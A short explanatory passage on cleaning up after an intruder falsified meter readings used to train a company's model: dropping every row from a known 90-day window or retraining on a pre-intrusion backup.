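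No deletion method can remove the effect of false rows the company has not identified. If it knows only that an intruder controlled a meter for 90 days, it can drop all 2,328 affected rows, about 13% of the table, without working out which readings were false. If it doesn't know when the attack happened, it is safer to retrain on a backup from before the earliest possible intrusion, or only on verified months, and accept a less accurate model until it collects more trusted data.
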